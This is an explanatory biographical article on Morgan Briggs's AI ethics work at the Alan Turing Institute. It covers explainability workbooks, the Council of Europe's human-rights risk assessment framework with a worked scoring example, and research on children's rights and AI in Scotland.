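# Morgan Briggs: data science and AI ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute

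## Education and arrival at the Alan Turing Institute, to 2021

Morgan Briggs is a data scientist who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She joined the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, after degrees at Wake Forest University in the United States and at Oxford. Her best-known work there is on how public bodies can keep AI systems in line with human rights. It includes a framework that her team proposed to the Council of Europe, research on children's rights, and research on data justice, the study of how collecting and using data reflects and shapes power and inequality. Her later work includes workbooks for civil servants and, in 2025 and 2026, papers on evaluating AI. Briggs wrote nearly all of this with colleagues, especially the ethicist David Leslie, so her own contribution is often hard to identify.

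### Wake Forest and Oxford

Briggs majored in religion and business data analytics at Wake Forest. She had always had the business school in mind. Shortly before graduating, she told the student newspaper Old Gold & Black that she came to religion through a class in her first autumn, whose professor encouraged her to take more. The paper had listed her business major as Business & Enterprise Management in her junior year, so she may have moved towards data partway through the degree.

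Her thesis in religion examined ethical theory and the theological foundations for intervention in the Holocaust, and she won funding to visit Auschwitz while working on it. Most of her data science research concerned food insecurity and food distribution. She also became co-president of Campus Kitchen, a student organisation that tackles food shortage in Winston-Salem. She described working on a farm and writing a paper on urban farming that used the research methods of both her majors. She sat on the university's honor and ethics council and was the student member of its Board of Trustees, where she spoke at each meeting for ten or fifteen minutes on a subject of her choice.

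In 2019 Briggs began the MSc in Social Data Science at the Oxford Internet Institute, as a member of Green Templeton College. On the college's *Morgan Briggs* page, written as she arrived, she explained why she combined quantitative and qualitative study. She wrote that food insecurity calls for an understanding of big data and knowledge of policy, institutions, and the people and places it affects every day. The Oxford course attracted her because it combined social science lectures with extensive quantitative classes. She had earlier made a similar point to the student newspaper, saying that she expected to use skills from studying religion in data science.

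### Joining the Turing

Briggs joined the Alan Turing Institute between the start of her MSc and the spring of 2021. Neither of two speaker biographies from 2023 gives the date. The earliest dated record of her there is a workbook on explaining AI decisions, which she and Leslie submitted for publication in March 2021. The workbook grew out of workshops held that January, but it does not name the people who ran them or give Briggs's job title. By 2023 she was Research Associate for Data Science and Ethics, according to the Scottish AI Summit, where she spoke that year.

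By then, Briggs was also an Associate Teaching Fellow with the Oxford Character Project, a University of Oxford programme that uses research on virtue ethics to train future leaders. She co-led weekly sessions there on virtue ethics and on organisational hazards in the technology sector. Virtue ethics focuses on what a person of good character would do, while most of the Turing's guidance covers the steps a project team should take and record.

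The institute Briggs had joined had more than 400 fellows in September 2019, but only some 70 researchers worked at the Turing itself, according to slides from the Alan Turing Institute (2022). The institute had set up its Public Policy Programme in May 2018 to help governments use data science and AI, and the programme's staff met hundreds of policymakers to find out where to focus. The programme's Ethics Theme worked on what public bodies owe to the people their AI systems affect, and how they can show that they have met that duty. The institute later named this field Ethics and Responsible Innovation.

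Leslie led the theme. In 2021, the trade association techUK listed him as Ethics Theme Lead and Ethics Fellow. He had taught ethics and social thought at Harvard, Yale and Princeton, according to the BMJ Research Forum's *David Leslie* page, and he served on the bureau of the Council of Europe's committee on AI. The AI Standards Hub lists his later titles as Director of Ethics and Responsible Innovation Research at the Turing and professor at Queen Mary University of London.

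Christopher Burr is a philosopher of cognitive science who was an Ethics Fellow at the Turing, according to the directory PhilPeople. He completed his doctoral thesis, on how embodied creatures make decisions, at Bristol in 2017, and came to the institute from the Oxford Internet Institute. Mhairi Aitken, an Ethics Research Fellow, is a sociologist with a particular interest in public engagement, according to her biography on the Alan Turing Institute site. She studied public engagement in health research at Edinburgh before working on machine learning in banking at Newcastle. Michael Katell and Cami Rincón were the other members of the group that wrote the Council of Europe proposal with Briggs.

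### The guides of 2019 and 2020

Much of this team's work builds on two guides that predate Briggs's first Turing publication. Leslie (2019) wrote the earlier one, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, alone, for officials who run AI projects in government departments. He sorted the possible harms of AI into six groups: discrimination, the loss of autonomy and redress, unexplainable outcomes, invasions of privacy, the weakening of social ties, and unreliability. He argued that redress can be lost because so many people share in designing, producing and running an AI system that a citizen injured by it may be unable to find anyone to hold responsible.

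Leslie answered with three layers, each more concrete than the one before:

- The SUM Values (the letters stand for support, underwrite and motivate) are respect, connect, care and protect. A team uses them to ask whether it should undertake the project at all.
- The FAST Track Principles are fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. They govern how the team builds and uses the system.
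- A process-based governance framework turns the values and principles into steps that the team follows and documents throughout the project.

Leslie drew the values from bioethics, which focuses on the individual patient, and from human rights, which give everyone legal entitlements. He also wanted project teams to match their ethical scrutiny to the possible harm, since a spam filter needs less attention than a system that detects cancer in blood samples. This relies heavily on their judgement, because they have to estimate the harm before they know how much scrutiny to apply. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), the guide became official government guidance, and the team behind the guide expanded it into eight workbooks between 2021 and 2023.

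The other guide, published in May 2020, had the narrower subject of explaining AI decisions. The Turing developed it with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. A review of the British AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti in October 2017 had recommended that the two organisations develop a framework for this, and the government gave them the job in April 2018. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states that the guidance is not a statutory code. Ignoring it is not itself illegal, but organisations must still meet the data protection duties underlying it.

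The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* has separate parts for data protection and compliance staff, technical teams and senior managers. Leslie was a principal co-author. Briggs's biography in the author notes to Wong and colleagues' *Exploring Children's Rights and Child-Centred AI*, a conference talk of April 2023, describes her role more narrowly, as "continued, ongoing work on AI explainability, building upon" the guide. Her contribution is thus the work that followed the guide, and the clearest examples are two workbooks from 2021.

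### Workbooks on explaining AI decisions

Leslie and Briggs (2021), in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, condensed the guide and added a case for a group to work through. They called the original "the most comprehensive practical guidance on AI explanation produced anywhere to date", which is praise from one of its own authors. Its core is a list of six things that a person might want to know about a decision:

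| Type of explanation | What the person learns |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system reached this result, in non-technical language |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which data went into the decision, and how |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to prevent bias, and whether it treated this person equitably |
| Safety and performance | What it did to make the system accurate, secure and robust |
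| Impact | How it considered the effects on the person and on society |

Each type includes process-based explanations, which show that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system, and outcome-based explanations, which deal with the particular result. If an applicant fails to get an interview and suspects bias, the employer might give a process-based explanation of how it checked that its training data were representative, and an outcome-based one that might show whether similar applicants received the same answer. The practical reason for asking for both is that an employer could do well on one and badly on the other.

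The workbook then sets out six tasks in the order they arise in a project. The team first chooses which explanations matter most, usually starting with rationale and responsibility. The team then collects and labels data with those explanations in mind, and builds a system from which it can extract them. Next, it turns the statistical output into reasons a layperson can follow, checking whether the correlations make sense in the case at hand. It trains the staff who will use the results neither to accept the system's output automatically nor to dismiss it without consideration. Last, it decides how to present the explanation, preferably in a conversation with a competent person rather than a one-way notice.

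After that summary, the new material is a case in which a company wants an AI tool to sift hundreds of job applications. The company has more than 6,000 past applications, collected over five years. It plans to let the system decide who gets an interview and to email the decisions automatically. The possible inputs include salary preference, past job titles, universities attended, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants could object that past hiring decisions may carry old prejudices into the model, that the application process changed over the five years, and that leaving out race would not help much if another input stood in for it.

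Participants must also choose a type of model. Linear regression gives each input a visible weight, while a neural network combines inputs in ways that are hard to follow. Leslie and Briggs add that a regression with 20 or 30 inputs also becomes hard to read, and that a model people can explain may still be unfair. Inviting or rejecting an applicant is a choice between categories, so by the workbook's definitions classification suits the task better than linear regression. This part of the case draws on a data scientist's training, but Leslie and Briggs do not say who wrote which parts, so attributing it to Briggs would be a guess.

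They suggest a workshop of 15 to 25 people, split into three rooms to discuss responsibility, data and fairness, with a checklist for each. They based the format on two workshops that the Turing held with the ICO and Manchester Metropolitan University in January 2021. A companion volume, also titled *Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), keeps the summary but replaces the recruitment case with one on machine learning in children's social care, a subject on which Leslie had led an ethics review the year before.

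Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the 'Explaining decisions made with AI' guidance*, reported on the ICO's consultation with 56 organisations that use AI and personal data to make decisions about customers. They wanted case studies of this kind. They found the guide clear and useful, but also long, and in places better suited to large organisations than to small firms without technical staff. The ICO ran this consultation on its own publication, and Hackston doesn't say how many organisations changed their practice, so it is better evidence of what readers wanted than of what the guide achieved. The guide has lasted. The government published a listing for *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2025) in January 2025, and the ICO put it under review after a new data law passed that June.

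### PATH-AI

Briggs's other early project, PATH-AI ("Mapping an Intercultural Path to Privacy, Agency and Trust in Human-AI ..."), compared the values behind AI guidance in Britain and Japan. The Turing led it with the University of Edinburgh and RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute, and public research funders in both countries paid for it. The University of Edinburgh Business School (2020) described the aim as bringing more of the world's cultures into the debate on AI ethics. The British side planned to work from January 2020 to the end of 2022, and the Japanese side, according to JST's *PATH-AI* page, until March 2023.

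Leslie was the principal investigator in Britain. *PATH-AI*, a set of slides from June 2021 (Wright, 2021), names Briggs as one of four team members from the Turing, and her 2023 biography calls her a researcher on the project. The interim report, *Privacy, agency and trust in human-AI ecosystems* (Wright, Leslie and colleagues, 2021), lists her last among its six authors. None of these sources links her to a particular part of the research.

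The pandemic began soon after the project did and changed its subject. Between April and August 2021 the researchers questioned 95 experts and members of the public about contact-tracing apps, online symptom checkers and care robots. The Japanese text of the report, Wright and colleagues' *人工知能と社会エコシステムの関係性*, gives the results at length. The researchers found that people in Britain tend to think of privacy and agency (the capacity to choose and act for oneself) as belonging to a separate individual with rights, while people in Japan tend to understand both through their relations with others and the setting they are in. They warn against treating this as a contrast between East and West, since views vary within each country and Japanese data law has moved closer to Europe's.

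British respondents worried that badly designed technology would hurt people, and many suspected technology companies of covertly privatising the National Health Service. Many Japanese interviewees feared that the technology would work too well and escape control, but as a group the Japanese were more optimistic and more comfortable with the idea of talking to a robot. Their greatest worry was that slow bureaucracy and overcautious companies were leaving Japan behind its competitors.

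A sample of 95 people across two countries cannot establish national attitudes, and the two teams also used different methods. The British team held interviews, while the Japanese team used a web form with set questions and room for written answers (RIKEN AIP, 2023). Some of the contrast may come from this difference, since only the interviewers could follow up on a worry mentioned in passing. The difference in method is less of a problem for the points on which the two groups agreed. Respondents in both countries felt that companies and governments knew far more about them than they knew in return, and that law and regulation had fallen behind. They asked for better public education and a real chance to take part in decisions about governance, a demand that Briggs and her colleagues were also building into their proposal to the Council of Europe.

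## Human-rights impact assessment for the Council of Europe, 2021 onwards

The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. In September 2019 it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether AI needed its own legal framework. One practical problem was how to check an AI system against human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Accuracy tests are not enough, because an accurate system can still leave people with no way to challenge a decision.

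The committee's feasibility study of December 2020 found existing law inadequate and proposed nine principles for a new framework. The Turing team then wrote a short primer on the study and a proposal of more than 300 pages for carrying out the impact assessments. Briggs is the last of six authors on the primer and the fifth of six on the proposal. Neither text specifies what each author contributed.

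### The primer

*Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (2021), by Leslie, Burr, Aitken, Josh Cowls, Katell and Briggs, addresses a general audience that the committee hoped would respond to its consultation. It explains machine learning, follows an imaginary team through each stage of an AI project to predict crop yields, and then introduces human rights law. Much of the rest condenses the committee's feasibility study, including its nine principles, which cover dignity, autonomy, prevention of harm, non-discrimination, transparency, privacy, accountability, democracy and the rule of law.

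Principles such as dignity are too general for a court to enforce, so the study links each one to rights that a person could claim and to obligations on states. Dignity, for example, leads to a right to know when one is dealing with a machine, and states should require organisations to tell people this wherever confusion could arise. The rule of law leads to a right to challenge court or police decisions that rely on AI, and states should allow outside audits of the systems involved. Some of these rights come directly from existing treaties, while others would be new or clarify older ones.

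In the primer, Leslie and colleagues also argue for legislation, seeing "a strong case for combining voluntary soft law approaches with mandatory governance". They write that organisations can adopt and amend voluntary codes quickly, but that critics have found many such codes tokenistic and that organisations have often used their own guidance to argue against regulation. When the committee consulted its members, 30 member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had adopted specific legal frameworks, all for self-driving cars.

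### The proposal and its risk analysis

In September 2021, the Turing submitted *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a method for doing the checks. The committee's policy group had outlined an impact assessment and wanted it to combine two existing practices: human rights due diligence, in which an organisation looks for the harm it may do to people's rights and acts to prevent it, and the technical assurance of AI. The group also wanted the effort to be proportionate to the risk. The resulting framework, HUDERAF, has four parts: a risk analysis, a stakeholder engagement process, an impact assessment (HUDERIA) and an assurance case.

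An example shows how they fit together. Suppose a regional authority wants an AI system to flag housing benefit claims for possible fraud. The system will cover 250,000 claimants, and the authority plans to suspend each flagged claim until an officer reviews it. The answers and scores below are invented, but the scales, formula and rules come from the proposal.

The authority's project team first summarises the system's purpose, its data, the people it may affect, the rights at stake and who is responsible for what. The team then completes the preliminary context-based risk analysis, which has more than 60 questions about risk factors. These are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, without necessarily causing it.

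Simple rules turn the answers into a report. The benefits system performs an essential function in a high-impact sector, so the report would list this as a major risk factor. It would also include instructions to examine the prevention of harm in the impact assessment and to cover safety and sustainability in the assurance case. If the team were unsure of an answer, the instruction would be to find out and come back. If the team could not establish a legal basis for the system, the instruction would be to stop.

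The team then estimates the likelihood and gravity of 20 possible harms, assuming the worst case for gravity:

| Score | Gravity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate or minor: no significant or lasting damage to dignity, autonomy or integrity | Unlikely |
| 2 | Serious: temporary damage | Possible |
| 3 | Critical: significant and enduring damage | Likely |
| 4 | Catastrophic: for example death, irreversible injury or loss of liberty | Very likely |

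A separate score reflects how many people the system could affect: 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million, and 2 for more. The Risk Index Number is the sum:

**Risk Index Number = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

It runs from 2.5 to 10. A score of 5 or less is low, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. The benefits team might produce these results:

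| Possible harm (invented example) | Gravity | People | Likelihood | Risk Index Number | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination against disabled claimants | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 | High |
| Physical or psychological harm, for example after an eviction | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 6.5 | High |
| Claimants unable to challenge a flag | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 5.5 | Moderate |
| Claimants unsure whether they are dealing with a machine | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | Low |

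The highest score, 7.5, determines the overall recommendation. The report therefore recommends full diligence in managing risks and engagement in which affected people share in decisions. The team must also ask experts and stakeholders to confirm that harm after an eviction is unlikely. Because the system covers more than 100,000 people, the report would also recommend an oversight board and a complete human rights impact assessment if the system's effects could last ten years or more.

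### Can a number represent a risk to rights?

Leslie and colleagues add severity and likelihood, which risk analysts usually multiply, because the steps on their scales are roughly logarithmic. In the bands for the number of people, for example, each limit is ten times the one before. Adding steps on such a scale corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. The sum also gives severity more weight, since gravity and the number of people together can contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4.

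They acknowledge that critics of this kind of scoring, including Louis Anthony Cox (2008) and Michael Krisper (2021), question how consistent and fine-grained the scores can be. They reply that they stress-tested the numbers, and that the scores are provisional because affected people help to reassess the harms later. They also accept that no cost-benefit calculation can capture a risk to human rights, and deny that their scale ranks one right above another.

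The reply is reasonable, but the provisional score helps decide how far the team involves affected people, so a team that underestimates a risk may also consult too little to discover its mistake. Small changes can also alter a risk's rating. With 100,000 claimants instead of 250,000, the inability to challenge a flag would score 5 and drop from moderate to low. In a system covering more than a million people, an unlikely catastrophe and a very likely minor harm would both score 7.

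The proposal is also inconsistent about a serious, likely harm to no more than 10,000 people. The text describes this as high risk, but the formula gives 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate. The recommendations for the two levels differ, so the Council would have had to settle which rating was right before anyone built the automated form.

### From engagement to the assurance case

The stakeholder engagement process has five steps:

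1. The team works out which groups the system affects most, and which of them are vulnerable or have little influence.
2. Team members consider how their own backgrounds may limit what they notice.
3. They decide how much influence stakeholders will have, on a scale that runs from informing and consulting them to partnering with them and empowering them to decide.
4. They choose methods that suit this objective and people's needs.
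5. They go back over the earlier steps with stakeholders, revise them and report back, and they repeat this throughout the project.

In the invented case, the team might realise that none of its members has claimed housing benefit. It decides to partner with claimants. A newsletter alone would only inform them, so the team holds focus groups and pays for transport and childcare. Claimants in shared housing explain that their records often look irregular for innocent reasons, and the team adds a group it had missed. Leslie and colleagues warn that engagement can become a public relations exercise. Teams may take budgets and deadlines into account, but they must record their reasons.

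The next part, HUDERIA, brings the team and the claimants together to reconsider the 20 harms. They discuss how each harm could happen and what the list has left out. They then assess severity under three headings, taken from United Nations guidance on business and human rights:

- Scale is the gravity of the harm. The four levels are the same as before, but participants now judge the actual circumstances instead of assuming the worst.
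- Scope is how many people the harm reaches and for how long, including its cumulative effects alongside other systems.
- Remediability is how far people can recover. It is high for an annoyance and very low for death or lasting injury.

Likelihood becomes secondary at this stage, so a team deals with the gravest harms first, even improbable ones. In the benefits system, a wrongful suspension might inconvenience a claimant with savings but leave one without savings in lasting debt. An average across all claimants would hide this difference, which is one reason the proposal includes claimants in the assessment.

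The participants then plan their response in a fixed order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, or compensate them. The authority could avoid most of the harm by continuing payments while an officer reviews the flag. It could reduce discrimination by testing how often the system wrongly flags each group, and it could repay any money it wrongly withheld. The plan names who is responsible for each measure and explains how claimants can complain. The team has to address every harm on the list, starting with the most severe.

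The last part is an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated goal. Assurance cases are common in safety-critical industries such as aviation and energy. The suggested goals are grouped as SAFE-D: safety, accountability, fairness, explainability, and data quality, integrity, protection and privacy. A team reflects on its goals, acts on them during the project, and then justifies its claims.

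Part of the fairness case for the benefits system might look like this:

| Element | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The system treats claimants fairly |
| Claim | It does not wrongly flag disabled claimants more often than others |
| Action | The team compared error rates before launch and changed the model |
| Evidence | Test results for each group, and records of officers' reviews |

A regulator or a claimants' group could then challenge the claim or the evidence. Leslie and colleagues give an example of evidence that may not withstand a challenge: a team posts its design plans to stakeholders, allows a week for objections and counts silence as approval. An assurance case opens a team's reasoning to inspection, but its value depends on someone having the time and knowledge to inspect it.

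All this is a lot of work for a project team, and the proposal includes an apology to the committee for its own length. It suggests combining the forms on a single digital platform. It limits the work mainly through proportionality, so that a low-risk system needs less engagement and more selective risk management. But a team has to complete the whole questionnaire to learn that its system is low-risk, and the proposal asks for some consultation even if the team finds no potential harm.

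### What the Council adopted

The Council's next committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, continued the work. Its treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, opened for signature on 5 September 2024, according to ICT4Peace's *HUDERIA*. LexBlog lists 16 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. A state that signs must also ratify the treaty to be bound to carry it out. The convention sets a baseline for managing the risks and impacts of AI but lets states choose their methods.

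On 28 November 2024 the committee adopted one such method. In the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), it traces the method to the "original proposal" that its predecessor had asked the Turing to prepare. The name HUDERIA, which had belonged to one part of the proposal, now covers the whole method. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds the first supporting materials. A comparison with the 2021 text shows how much changed:

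| Proposal of 2021 | Adopted HUDERIA |
|---|---|
| Preliminary risk analysis with an automatic report | Context-based risk analysis (COBRA), with similar risk factors but no set rules for turning answers into instructions |
| Risk Index Number | No set formula; users choose a numerical, qualitative or mixed method |
| Five-step stakeholder engagement, with a minimum level of consultation | Much the same five steps, but users decide whether to carry them out |
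| Impact assessment, with likelihood secondary to severity | Impact assessment that considers severity and probability together |
| Mitigation plan within the impact assessment | Mitigation plan as a separate, fourth element |
| Assurance case | Not among the four elements |

The Council kept much of the Turing team's thinking, including the definition of a risk factor, which it left almost word for word, the reflection on team members' own backgrounds, and the order of preference for dealing with harm. It also expanded the question of whether to build a system at all. Under what it calls "zero questions", a team considers whether existing technology would solve the problem better and whether it has suitable data and enough staff.

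The Council mostly removed the compulsory and mechanical elements. In the 2021 questionnaire, a system affecting 250,000 people fell into a numbered band and triggered a major risk factor. The 2026 materials include a similar question but replace the bands with examples, from a charity's chatbot to a digital identity scheme for more than 50 million people. This avoids the false precision of the Risk Index Number. It also means that two authorities with the same system could both follow the method and reach different conclusions.

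The change in the role of probability may matter more. Under the proposal, the benefits team would have planned for harm after an eviction before dealing with milder but more likely problems. Under the adopted version, the team could deal with the milder problems first, because the Council tells users to weigh probability and severity together when setting priorities.

To limit the burden of assessment, the Council of Europe uses what it calls triage. A team that finds no likely impact on rights after the first stage can stop there, so that the method is "not onerous for minimal or low-risk AI systems". The Council also lets users change the order of the elements or apply only some of them. This makes HUDERIA much easier to adopt than the 2021 proposal, but an organisation could leave out engagement with affected people, which was essential in that proposal.

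The adopted method, HUDERIA, is also voluntary, so it is open to the primer's criticism that voluntary codes can be tokenistic and that organisations apply them unevenly. The Council answers that states which join the convention must meet its obligations whichever method they use. HUDERIA has no legal effect of its own, so how much protection these obligations provide depends on what each state requires of its public bodies and companies. The Council also specifies that the supporting materials are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards.

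### Status in 2026

The Committee of Ministers approved the methodology on 26 February 2025 and the first supporting materials a year later. In June 2025 the Council launched a HUDERIA Academy and Platform, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*. The Turing team had wanted interactive tools for carrying out assessments from the start, but the 2026 edition still describes them as a future possibility. The Council planned to complete its guidance on stakeholder engagement, and on who is responsible for what, during 2026.

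On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* and called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee wants the government to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. Leslie had testified before the committee.

The summary of the report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights does not mention HUDERIA, so the committee's recommendations are not a judgement on the method. They are still relevant to its main weakness, because HUDERIA is voluntary and an AI Bill could make assessment compulsory. A regulator would also need a way to sort systems by their risk to rights, and the Council's risk analysis is one option. The committee also objected that powerful developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, and wanted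 responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. HUDERIA will be of limited help with this until the Council completes its guidance on roles and responsibilities.

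## Children's rights and data justice research, 2021 to 2023

Briggs's role is clearest in the Turing's research on children's rights, which began in 2021 when the team tested guidance from UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children. She is the first author of an article on the research, and by 2023 she co-led the Ethics Theme's programme on children's rights, according to the Scottish AI Summit.

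### UNICEF's guidance and the Turing pilot

UNICEF produced the guidance with the government of Finland and published a first draft in September 2020. It had reviewed 19 national AI strategies and found that the few specific mentions of children's rights mostly concerned education, health and privacy. In UNICEF's *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020), the agency argues that AI systems affect many children whom the designers never had in mind. Children also find it harder than adults to understand these systems or to correct mistakes in their data. UNICEF consulted more than 200 experts and almost 250 children, and drew on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to set nine requirements for governments and companies:

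| Requirement | In plain terms |
|---|---|
| Development and well-being | AI should help children reach their potential |
| Inclusion | Children should be able to take part in shaping AI |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | AI should serve all children |
| Data and privacy | Organisations should protect what they know about a child |
| Safety | AI should not put children in danger |
| Transparency, explainability and accountability | Children should know how AI affects them, and someone should answer for it |
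| Knowledge in government and business | Officials and companies should know children's rights and uphold them |
| Preparation | Children should learn enough now to contribute to responsible AI later |
| An enabling environment | Everyone should have the means to contribute |

UNICEF kept the requirements general so that countries could adapt them, and asked organisations to try them out. Eight did so in 2021, according to Pauwels's *How to design AI for children* (2021). Most of the pilots listed in UNICEF's *Pilot testing 'Policy Guidance on AI for Children'* dealt with a particular product or service, such as a Finnish chatbot that gives young people information about mental health. The Turing team was revising its 2019 guide for the public sector, so it asked public bodies what stood in the way of child-centred AI, meaning AI designed and governed to take account of children's rights,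 needs and views.

*Is the public sector ready for child-centred AI?*, by Briggs, Aitken and Leslie, reports on 14 hour-long interviews that the team held between June and August 2021 with people working in health, education, regulation and other sectors. The semi-structured interviews focused on three of UNICEF's requirements: inclusion, knowledge in government and business, and preparation. All three concern what people know and whether they can take part, which is easier to explore in interviews than the safety of a particular system.

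The interviewees thought the public knew little about data, and they were themselves unsure how to apply the GDPR, the data protection law. They did not know which guidance on children and AI to follow because so many organisations were drafting it, and they wanted the documents brought together. They also wanted UNICEF to make its guidance more practical, with recommendations for each sector and wording suited to children's ages.

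Fourteen interviews are enough to identify such problems but not to show how common they are. The finding on data literacy also reflects only what officials believed about the public. The last two wishes are in tension, because separate advice for each sector would add to the many existing documents unless someone coordinated it.

Briggs and colleagues concluded that children and young people must help inform decisions about AI in the public sector. They admitted that "our research has only investigated one side of the story", because they had not yet heard from children. They planned to interview them in 2022 and use the interviews in a workbook for civil servants.

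### Why consult children?

Aitken and Briggs (2022) set out the reasons at greater length in *Engaging children with AI ethics*. They object to teaching children about AI only as preparation for jobs, and want children to become a "critical public" that can question AI and hold its developers to account. An organisation might consult children because it is right, because it helps the organisation, or because it leads to better results for children and society. Aitken and Briggs favour the last reason and warn that self-interest alone can produce consultation for show. One of the 2021 interviewees had similarly said that an organisation can find plenty of measures to prove that it included children, even if the children did not understand what was going on.

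Their main example is how pupils were graded in 2020, when the pandemic forced the cancellation of school exams. The regulator Ofqual feared that teachers' predicted grades would be too generous, so it used an algorithm to adjust them in line with each school's past results. A strong pupil could therefore get a lower grade because earlier pupils at the same school had done badly. The algorithm was less reliable for small classes, most of which were in private schools, so pupils in them were more likely to keep their predicted grades. After protests and legal action, pupils received the grades their teachers had predicted.

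Aitken and Briggs conclude that nobody can claim to have developed a system ethically if it could affect children and was designed without their views. The exam case supports this only in part. Pupils might well have objected to a grade that depended on their school's record, but a statistician could have spotted the advantage for small classes without asking them. The standard is also very broad, since many systems could affect a child in some way.

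They argue more persuasively that children can contribute without detailed technical knowledge, because children know the settings where adults will use the technology. Researchers should therefore start by asking what children already know, what they want to know and what matters to them.

### The Scottish project

The team tried this approach in Scotland, whose AI strategy of March 2021 had adopted UNICEF's guidance. The Scottish AI Alliance, a partnership between the Scottish Government and The Data Lab, carries out the strategy. Steph Wright, who heads the Alliance, writes in the foreword to Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026) that the project began with conversations with Aitken and Briggs in autumn 2021. Children's Parliament, which has promoted children's rights in Scotland since 1996, ran the project with them. The Turing paid for the first stage,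 from June 2022 to March 2023, and the Alliance paid for the rest. The Alliance named Aitken as project lead, while Briggs's biography describes her as co-lead of the wider programme on children's rights.

Wright, Aitken and Wong wrote in *Exploring Children's Rights in AI* that researchers had studied teenagers' views on AI but had done very little work with primary schools. The first workshops began with children's rights and human dignity before introducing AI.

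The first stage involved 87 children aged 7 to 11 from schools in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Stirling and Shetland. According to Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2023), 13 of them became "Investigators", who met online for six 90-minute sessions and reported their classmates' views. Between sessions, the classes worked through five sets of activities. Briggs and three Turing colleagues wrote that they had travelled around Scotland to work with all 87 children.

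In one activity, the children designed a system to predict what equipment a playground would need, using data from their own schools. A ten-year-old from Stirling noticed that more of the playground's users were older children, so the system favoured them. The older children then got what they wanted more and more often, and the younger children had no say. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's predictions change people's behaviour, and that behaviour produces the data for the next predictions.

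At the start, 78 of the children answered a survey, and only 11 were confident that they knew what AI was and what it did in their lives. One child wondered whether the school bell was AI. As they learned more, they liked the idea of using AI to protect the environment and keep children safe. They worried about companies collecting their data, games that tempt children to spend money, and decisions that nobody could reverse. Some feared that AI would take adults' jobs, which would affect their families. Nearly all agreed that children should help decide how adults make and use AI.

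These results show what the children thought after months of guided discussion, and Scottish children in general may think differently. The researchers had taught them about data and bias, which was hard to avoid because the children knew so little at first. The children's strong support for taking part is also unsurprising in a project designed around participation. Many were unsure how they wanted to be involved in AI development when the researchers asked them. Public bodies had said in 2021 that they did not know how to involve children, and the first stage left much of that problem unsolved.

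In March 2023 the Investigators and the Turing team presented the project together at the Scottish AI Summit, which drew more than 400 people. In the second stage, each class studied one theme with a local organisation working on AI. The Investigators then drew up 12 "calls to action" and presented them to government officials and others in June 2024. They wanted companies to ask children before using their data to train AI, schools to teach pupils about AI, and teachers to use it without being replaced by it.

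The last stage produced an online course for adults who work with AI and a pack of six lessons for primary schools. By then, 140 children had taken part. The pack's materials had 4,722 downloads in their first six months, but Children's Parliament accepts that it is too early to report any lasting effect on pupils. The evidence of an effect on policy is better. Judy Robertson, a University of Edinburgh professor who worked on a draft AI curriculum for Scottish schools, said children's rights were at the centre of the draft because of Children's Parliament's campaigning.

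### Comparing the guidance

The complaint about competing guidance led to a separate study, published in November 2023 by Mahomed, Aitken and colleagues. Briggs is the last of its five authors. *AI, Children's Rights, & Wellbeing* compares how far 13 international frameworks, including both binding and voluntary documents, cover the rights in the UN convention, children's well-being, and practical recommendations.

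All 13 frameworks mentioned children's rights, but fewer than half covered more than 50% of the content from the convention that the researchers looked for. The frameworks agreed on protecting children from exploitation. Most relied on governments to regulate others but did not sufficiently address the risk that governments might infringe children's rights. Most also dealt more with the risks of technology than its benefits, although children tend to be enthusiastic about it. Fewer than half mentioned an impact assessment for children's rights, and only one discussed the environmental effects of AI on children.

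Mahomed and colleagues offer the comparison as a starting point. A public body can use it to see what each document leaves out, but most of the recommendations the researchers found were general, so an official assessing a particular system would still have to work out what to do.

UNICEF has since revised its guidance twice, releasing version 2.0 in 2021 and version 3.0 in 2025. Version 3.0 has ten requirements, according to *UNICEF*, a summary by the UN information centre UNRIC. The requirement on knowledge in government and business, which the Turing team had studied, no longer appears under that name. UNICEF added one requirement on regulation and oversight and another on responsible practice. It also added material on AI companions, AI-generated sexual abuse images, child labour in the supply chain and environmental harm.

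### Data justice

In Scotland, the team treated children as experts on their own lives. It applied the same idea to communities around the world in the Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice project. Briggs's biography in the notes to her 2023 talk with Wong lists the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the European Union founded in 2020, as one of the project's funders.

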